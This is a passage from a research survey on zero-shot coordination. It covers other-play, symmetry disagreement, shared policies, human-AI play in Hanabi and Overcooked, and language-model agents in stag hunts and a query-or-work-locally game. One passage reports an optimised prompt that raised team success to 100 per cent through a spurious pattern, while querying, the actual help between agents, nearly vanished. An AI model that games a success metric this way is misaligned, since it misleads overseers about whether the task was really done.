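Hu and colleagues argued that no learning method that both designers used could do better than other-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this holds only if the policies that maximise the other-play objective are compatible. In their counterexample, two agents play two rounds of a game with two levers. They earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they choose different ones, and after the first round each sees which lever the other chose.

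The agents can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Each rule earns 0.5 on average over the two rounds, so other-play ranks them equally, and different training runs produced different rules. When an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than poor training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play in Hanabi.

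They then fixed the method by having each designer train up to 32 policies and keep the one that scores highest on an arbitrary function shared by all the designers. They proved that this is optimal, and in two small games it brought cross-play close to the best possible score. Even so, they reject it as a solution, because agreeing on an arbitrary function beforehand is the kind of convention that zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid. They would rather let designers agree only on general principles, such as repeating what has already worked, although they admit that it's hard to distinguish exactly between general principles and implementation details.

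### When designers disagree about the symmetries

Other-play also requires the designers to use the same set of symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes two extremes. If the designer lists no symmetries, other-play reduces to self-play. If the designer allows every possible change to a policy, including changes that turn good policies into bad ones, the agent learns the best reply to a random partner.

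Both mistakes lower the score in the lever game. A designer who overlooks the symmetry among the nine levers gets an agent that always pulls one of them. So does a designer who wrongly treats all ten levers as interchangeable, because with a random partner a lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09. If the partner's designer used the correct symmetries, the partner pulls the odd lever, so the two agents never match and earn nothing, compared with an average of 0.11 for two self-play agents.

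*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) covers a related case, in which the agents have different versions of the game. Rescue robots with different sensors, for instance, may represent the same disaster site differently. Agents trained on the assumption that everyone knows the same game may then do badly. The proposed solution is to train on many distorted versions of the game. The designers still have to agree on which games and distortions are likely.

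Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding the symmetries is a hard computational problem. They avoided it by using level-k reasoning. Hu and colleagues had tried that method without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive cross-play scores in Hanabi.

Some conventions are arbitrary even though no symmetry connects them. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 for matching on either of two actions, but one action gives it immediately and the other gives it a step later, with no penalty for the delay. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the game, but strangers still have no way to choose between the plans. Muglich and colleagues therefore use a broader set of relabellings, which only have to turn optimal policies into other optimal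 policies. Their program learns these relabellings from trained agents, without access to the rules of the game. Agents trained with these relabellings coordinated better with strangers than agents trained with the game's own symmetries.

Removing arbitrary conventions may also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) considers episodes in which several objects remain interchangeable even after relabelling. It gives the agents their shared attention as an extra signal, with a role similar to that of a focal point among people. Researchers also test language models in games with shuffled signals, as in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

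Smaller differences between designers seem to matter less. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. They trained each version eight times on Yokai, a cooperative game, and discarded the 11 versions that did poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that other-play tolerates differences in code, at least in one game. But they did not vary the symmetries, so the result doesn't show that other-play tolerates disagreement about those.

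*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies IPPO, in which each agent learns separately with its own critic, and varies the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for choosing more randomly. As its title indicates, a large bonus leads agents to treat interchangeable options alike, even without other-play, which is meant to achieve the same result by shuffling labels.

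### Giving every agent the same policy

A designer who controls the whole team can avoid mismatched conventions by giving every agent a copy of one policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a team is at an equilibrium whenever no small change to the shared policy helps. Suppose one agent could raise the reward by switching to action a, and all *n* agents instead shift a small probability ε to a. The chance that exactly one of them switches as a result is about nε, and this raises the reward on average. The chance that two or more switch is of the order of ε², so any harm this does is negligible when ε is small enough. The shared policy would therefore improve, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem also covers agents in different surroundings, such as robots that start in different places, provided each is equally likely to start in any of them.

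To improve such a team, at least two agents have to change together, and whether small joint changes help depends on whether the shared policy randomises. Take the two identical taxis, which earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. If they drive to work with probabilities p and q, they average

1 + p + q − 2pq.

The best shared policy is a coin toss, which gives an average of 1.5. If one taxi raises its probability of choosing one option by d and the other lowers its own by d, the average rises to 1.5 + 2d², reaching 2 when the taxis always choose differently. If both shift by d in the same direction, the average falls to 1.5 − 2d². Owners who adjust their taxis separately could therefore make the team better or worse.

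Emmons and colleagues proved that this is the general pattern. Except in certain degenerate games, where several agents are indifferent between actions or randomising has no effect on the reward, a locally optimal shared policy is stable under small joint changes if and only if it is deterministic. They also searched for the best shared policy in randomly generated games with two to five agents and two to five actions. When all the rewards were random, the best policy they found was unstable in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the number of agents and actions. In games that always gave the highest rewards to agents who chose the same action, the best policy they found was always stable.

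A stable shared policy may not be optimal. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all play a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c. Robots with the same policy can't decide which of them should play b. Their best chance of getting exactly one b is for each to play b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which works only 39 per cent of the time. They do better if all play a, although a team with assigned roles would earn slightly more.

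### Learning the game or learning the team

Some teams train together without developing private conventions. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested whether IPPO agents can work with a partner that learned by a different method. In their simulated task, two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. Each agent receives its own reward, so the task isn't strictly a shared-reward game.

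They compared IPPO with their own method, rotation policy training. It keeps three policies for each of the four agents, each learning by a different algorithm, and randomly picks one of the three for each agent in every episode. Each policy therefore trains with a changing mix of partners. The method takes three times as many training steps to give every policy the same practice as an IPPO agent. In the test, they replaced one agent in each episode with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm. The table shows average rewards, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

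| Training method | Usual partners | With one unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotation policy training | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| One policy per role | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

IPPO's average didn't fall when an unfamiliar partner joined, which suggests that its agents had not come to depend on their training partners. LeRoy and Kolb also conclude from the overlapping standard deviations that IPPO matches rotation policy training. The overlap is weak evidence because standard deviations measure how much individual results vary, not how precisely the averages are known. If the spread is between independent episodes, a difference of 45 would be statistically significant with a little over 100 episodes per method.

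The test may also have made coordination easy, since three of the four agents were familiar and spotting and chasing targets may not require arbitrary agreements. In the lever game, practising with varied partners wouldn't solve the problem. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best reply to a collection of self-play agents is to choose among the nine levers, because none of those agents pulls the odd one.

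A driving simulation also showed no sign of private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents in five separate runs, and they did about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. Perhaps the road layout settles most of the choices that would otherwise be arbitrary. Self-play therefore seems to be a problem mainly in tasks with several incompatible ways to succeed, and cross-play can directly test whether a task has them.

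### People as partners

Agents that coordinate well with similar programs may still do badly with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi once with their best other-play agent and once with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same method. The other-play agent got the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

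People also make mistakes, which hurt an agent more in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the strongest opponent and expects a reward of 3, but it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it earn 8, but if the partner makes a mistake, they both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

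They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test this in a larger setting. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In some of the five kitchens the cooks get in each other's way, and in others they have to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play, some in a small population whose members practised with one another, and some with a human model, a network that imitates people. For each kitchen, the researchers kept 12 to 17 games between people. The human model learned from about half of these games, and a second network learned from the rest and stood in for a person in simulated tests.

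The self-play agents earned high rewards when paired with each other, but when paired with the simulated person, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with the human model did considerably better, though not as well as agents that had trained with the simulated person itself.

The researchers also tested the assumption of optimal teammates directly, with a planning program. At each step, the program worked out the best joint plan, made its own first move, then replanned after seeing its partner's move. Two such planners cooperated very well, but when one was paired with the simulated person, the reward fell sharply, mostly because its plans relied on the partner moving faster than people do. Replanning didn't help enough, because each new plan again assumed an optimal partner.

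A planner with an exact model of the simulated person did much better, but with the imperfect human model it often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. A poor teammate model can therefore be worse than assuming the teammate plays optimally, at least for a planner that treats the model's predictions as certain.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens. Each person played with only one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model earned more than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Over all five kitchens, their advantage was significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games that were incomplete or in which people were plainly not cooperating. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance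 (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents tended to stick to the habits they had learned together. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In another, they acted as if everyone would circulate in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation. The agents trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

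In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to cook well, because they could leave the work to the model. Carroll and colleagues got better results by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the model. Agents may need to learn good teamwork before they learn to allow for an imperfect partner.

Later researchers trained agents with a wider range of partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi trained with partners that followed different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average score people reached with an expert human partner. The margin was only just significant (p = 0.045).

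Training with varied partners isn't enough if they all pursue the highest reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the best choice but a person prefers to make tomato soup. An agent that had practised with many kinds of efficient partner ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. The agent had learned several ways to reach the optimum, but not what to do with a partner who wanted something else. The paper proposes adding partners with inefficient preferences to the training.

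Recent work puts more emphasis on adapting during play. *CooT* (2025) trains agents to adjust to a partner from their interaction, and its human study had participants play Overcooked with seven agents in each of three kitchens. *ConventionPlay* adds that an agent shouldn't always adapt to its partner, because the partner may be following an inferior convention. Its agent first tests whether the partner can change. If so, the agent keeps signalling the better convention. Otherwise, it goes along with the partner. It did about as well as earlier methods with partners that never changed. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, it did better than those methods with partners that could adapt. The partners in these comparisons were programs, and people may adapt more slowly or give up on an agent that seems stubborn.

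## Language-model agents in coordination games

A language model usually plays a coordination game without having practised it. It reads a prompt that explains the rules, then picks an action. Its expectations of its teammates come from the prompt and its general training. Copies of one model share the same habits, so they resemble partners from the same training run, while models from different developers are more like partners from separate runs.

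### Copies with no messages and no history

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a model can coordinate in a single round without messages. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller models with downloadable weights. They gave each copy the payoff table, told it that the other player was running the same model, and had it state a probability for each of its actions. The two-player games had 2 to 10 actions, and each pair of copies played a game 12 to 30 times. The study included about 53,000 tests.

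A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total reward, and −1 is the worst cell in the table. A positive score doesn't always mean the copies found the better equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, a score of 0 corresponds to the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2/3, so copies that settled on (L, L) would score 0.25. In the stag hunt table above, a score of 0 corresponds to (Hare, Hare), and identical copies score above 0 only if they hunt stag more than a third of the time.

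Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the optimum in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the stag hunt. Two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. Having more actions to choose from made little difference.

The smaller models did much worse when the players had to choose different actions, as in the taxi game, and several scored below −0.5. Two taxis that always chose the same passengers would score −1. Identical copies can do no better than each tossing a coin, which would score 0, so a high score requires some difference between them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, perhaps because its copies played as Player 1 and Player 2 and could use the numbers to assign roles.

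Results were also poor in games between two teams of two or three agents each. In the team version of the coordination game, the best two models tested scored only 0.13 with two actions, and both scored below 0 with three. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games to save money, so these results don't show how those models would do in teams.

Even a small model can coordinate in a larger group if it can see how earlier rounds went. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B played a stag hunt that required everyone to take part. They couldn't exchange messages, but after each of the 20 rounds they saw a summary of the group's result and, in some conditions, one another's past actions. In 180 such episodes, they settled on the better equilibrium with almost any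 amount of information.

### Why copies match

Two copies of a model can make the same choice without reasoning about each other. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 90 per cent of the time. Two copies then match in 82 per cent of rounds (0.9² + 0.1²). The same model matches in only 18 per cent of rounds with a partner that picks the second option 90 per cent of the time.

A copy might also make the Kantian assumption that its partner will choose as it does. In every prompt, Sinishaw and colleagues said that the partner was a copy, so their results can't separate this reasoning from shared habit. Researchers could separate the two by telling some copies that they were playing with a different model while keeping the actual partner the same.

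Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GT-HARMBENCH* that some of the matching depends on habit. In 180 stories in which two players had to choose the same option without talking, models succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the prompt included the payoffs. When the researchers put the options in random order, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which evidently relied more on the content of the options. Habits like choosing the first option help copies of a model match each other, but success that depends on them doesn't predict how the model will do with a partner that has other habits.

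### Teams of different models

Teams of different models generally coordinate somewhat worse than teams of copies of one model, though the difference is often small. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models across all their games, the pairs did 6 points worse on average than pairs of copies. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams of three models with teams of copies, using 10 or 20 runs per team. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most did better on the parts of the task that didn't need coordination.

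In Hanabi, language models avoid the collapse in scores that Hu and colleagues found when separately trained agents played together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Perhaps the models learned similar conventions from human writing about the game. Their scores also had less room to fall, since the separately trained agents scored about 24 with their own partners.

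Mixed teams can do better than teams of identical models when interests conflict. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated by exchanging messages. In the most competitive setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 per cent of the best joint result, compared with 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The advantage shrank as the negotiators' goals became more compatible, so it may not carry over to games with a shared reward.

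Models differ less in how well they coordinate when they have a history of play to learn from. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials of 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Sixteen of the 25 models played against one another, and the rest played against fixed strategies. The models' coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. However, the coordination group included matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so the group's average is a poor measure of how often two models find a better joint outcome.

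### One-word messages in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested messages in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10. Otherwise, stag hunters earn nothing and hare hunters earn 3. A player should therefore hunt stag only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will too. If the others choose independently, each has to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag.

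The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. They played three rounds and could see the results of earlier ones. In the version with messages, each player sent one word to the group before every round.

| Team | Stag without messages | Stag with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs, each from one family | 52.2% | 100% |

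The most common message was "stag", which made up 73 per cent of the words in successful rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

Aumann's objection to promises doesn't apply to this version of the stag hunt. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. The messages might have been less effective with the payoffs in Aumann's example.

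The messages probably helped by changing what the models expected of each other, since the payoffs stayed the same and the prompt already described four stag hunters as the best collective outcome. But the prompt for the message stage also included an instruction to use the one-word messages to coordinate with the others. That instruction may have helped by itself, and a control group that wrote messages but received none would have shown whether it did. Madmoun and Lahlou don't state how many stag hunt trials they ran. They repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, but in a game about contributing to a common fund, so the repeat doesn't confirm the stag hunt result for those models.

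### High-stakes stories

The full GT-HarmBench test consists of 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, two defence ministers must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models each played both sides without exchanging messages, and in the main test they saw the story without numerical payoffs. They reached the best joint outcome in 80 per cent of the 180 coordination stories, only 57 per cent of the 317 stag hunts, and almost all of 28 stories with no conflict.

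Averages for the stag hunt hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of five models made the choice that was best for the two players together.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 2 |

Comparing the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma helps to explain the stag hunt scores. Cooperation can be a selfish player's best reply in the stag hunt, but never in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated mainly in the stag hunt, as a selfish player who understands the incentives might. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated equally often in both games, so its high stag hunt score may come from a general tendency to cooperate. GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Caution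 about its partner may explain its stag hunt score, but self-interest can't explain both results.

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes for six models by adding text to the stories, for instance about messages between the players or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each. The mediator, who provides the shared signal that separate agents lack, raised the share of best outcomes over all the games from 62 to about 93 per cent. Messages helped less, and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 per cent. A model that predicted the other player would give way often went straight ahead.

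### A game that requires 90 per cent confidence

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which helping a teammate reduces an agent's immediate reward. Each of two agents has to choose between options, one of which is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. In the work stage, an agent can either answer a local question for a reward of 0.35, or give up 0.10 to query its partner's case and then post a warning. An agent later gets 0.15 if its own final choice is right and another 0.50 if both agents' choices are right.

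If every warning is accurate and useful, and an agent without one always chooses wrongly, the work stage has these payoffs:

| | Query | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Local | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Let q be the probability that the partner queries. Querying then yields 0.65q − 0.10 and working locally yields 0.35 + 0.15q, so querying is better only if q is above 0.90. It is an equilibrium for both agents to query, and also for both to work locally. The querying equilibrium is payoff-dominant, but the local one is risk-dominant, because an agent that deviates alone loses 0.45 from the local equilibrium and only 0.05 from the querying one.

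This threshold would be much lower if each agent received the average of the two payoffs. A mismatch would then give each agent 0.20, and querying would be worthwhile once q exceeded 0.30. The agents need so much confidence mainly because one of them bears the whole loss from a mismatch.

### Why training can favour the safe choice

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, analyse a similar problem using a simplified two-turn game in which two language models work on a hard question. In each turn, an agent can collaborate by offering a partial idea, for an immediate reward of C, or work independently, for a larger immediate reward of I. If both collaborate in the first turn, each earns S in the second regardless of what it does. Otherwise, each does best by working independently in the second turn, so only the first choice matters.

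| | Collaborate | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | C + S, C + S | C + I, 2I |
| Independent | 2I, C + I | 2I, 2I |

Suppose C = 0.2, I = 0.5 and S = 1. Two collaborators then earn 1.2 each and two independent agents earn 1.0. An agent that collaborates alone gets 0.7.

Park and colleagues consider agents that maximise their expected reward plus τ times the entropy of their policy. Like HASAC's agents, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, with temperature τ. When τ is very large, both agents choose almost at random. Against such a partner, collaborating earns 0.95 and working independently earns 1.0. As τ falls, each agent therefore becomes more likely to work independently, which makes collaboration less attractive to the other. When τ reaches zero, both work independently, although they would earn more by collaborating.

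This happens because the action that does better against a random partner is the risk-dominant one. Collaboration is risk-dominant if

C + S − 2I > I − C, or S > 3I − 2C.

In the example, S would have to exceed 1.1. (The main statement of this result in *MAPoRL* swaps C and I, but the proof gives the version used here.) Collaboration is already an equilibrium once S exceeds 2I − C, or 0.8. When S is between 0.8 and 1.1, two collaborators would have no reason to change, but agents that start at random and gradually reduce τ will not become collaborators. At low τ, the game also has other equilibria, including one close to full collaboration, so the result depends on where the agents start.

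Park and colleagues propose raising the reward for successful collaboration. Sharing the rewards would also work in this example. If a mismatch were worth 0.85 to both agents, an agent whose partner chose at random would earn 1.025 on average by collaborating and 0.925 by working independently. Their training method for real language models partly shares rewards, because each agent's reward includes the average score of all the agents' later answers. They report that training models together improved their collaboration, but training only one was not enough.

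### Selection, understanding or execution

An agent in Malenfant's game may do local work for one of three reasons. It may understand the game but doubt that its partner will query. It may have misunderstood the payoffs. Or it may have tried to query and failed, for instance by giving its answer in the wrong format. All three lead to the same low team reward, but only the first is a problem of equilibrium selection, in which agents settle on the safer equilibrium.

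Malenfant's experiments measure each step, which helps separate these reasons. In the full game, agents could post warnings but couldn't discuss beforehand whether to query. The table gives average percentages over 45 episodes for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Queried | Passed on the information | Used the required format | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
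| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 89 | 100 | 78 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 51 | 44 | 22 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44 | 44 | 69 | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 27 | 2 | 49 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also queried less often as the cost of querying rose, from 99 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15 to 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40. An agent that counted only its own payoff would stop at 0.15, where querying is no longer a best reply even to a partner that queries. The two joint plans are equally good at 0.30, and the model rarely queried above that cost, so it seems to have compared joint plans, as a team reasoner would.

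The table suggests that Fable 5 had a problem with execution as well as a reluctance to query, because it rarely passed on what it learned and often used the wrong format. A second experiment makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the payoffs. Each of the five models worked with a scripted partner that always queried and used warnings correctly, so the model had no reason to doubt it. Each model made 3,015 decisions with varying costs and rewards, and answered at least 99.7 per cent of separate questions about which action had the higher payoff correctly. Yet Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of the cases where local work would have given it a higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. Some of their written explanations gave protecting the partner from the unsafe option as the reason for accepting the loss.

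Team success can also overstate how much agents help each other. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark 1.1's prompts, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but querying almost disappeared. The option with the highest visible value had always been the unsafe one, and the new prompts instructed the model to avoid it, so the agents could succeed without helping each other. When Malenfant removed this pattern, team success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, team success fell to zero.

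Teammates can also see a different action from the one an agent chose. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies stag hunts in which some of the public information about earlier choices is false. It records each agent's original choice separately from the action shown to later agents, and calculates the group's result from each set of records. Without this separation, a drop in the recorded success rate may look like a loss of trust even when the agents' own choices haven't changed.

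None of Malenfant's experiments directly tests the 90 per cent threshold, because the scripted partner always queries and a real partner's intentions are unknown. To test it directly, an experimenter would tell the model how likely its partner is to query, and vary that probability while keeping the payoffs fixed. A model that maximises its own payoff and switches to querying at about 90 per cent understands the game, so if it works locally with an unknown partner, the likely reason is doubt about the partner. If a model works locally even when its partner is certain to query, that doubt can't be the cause.
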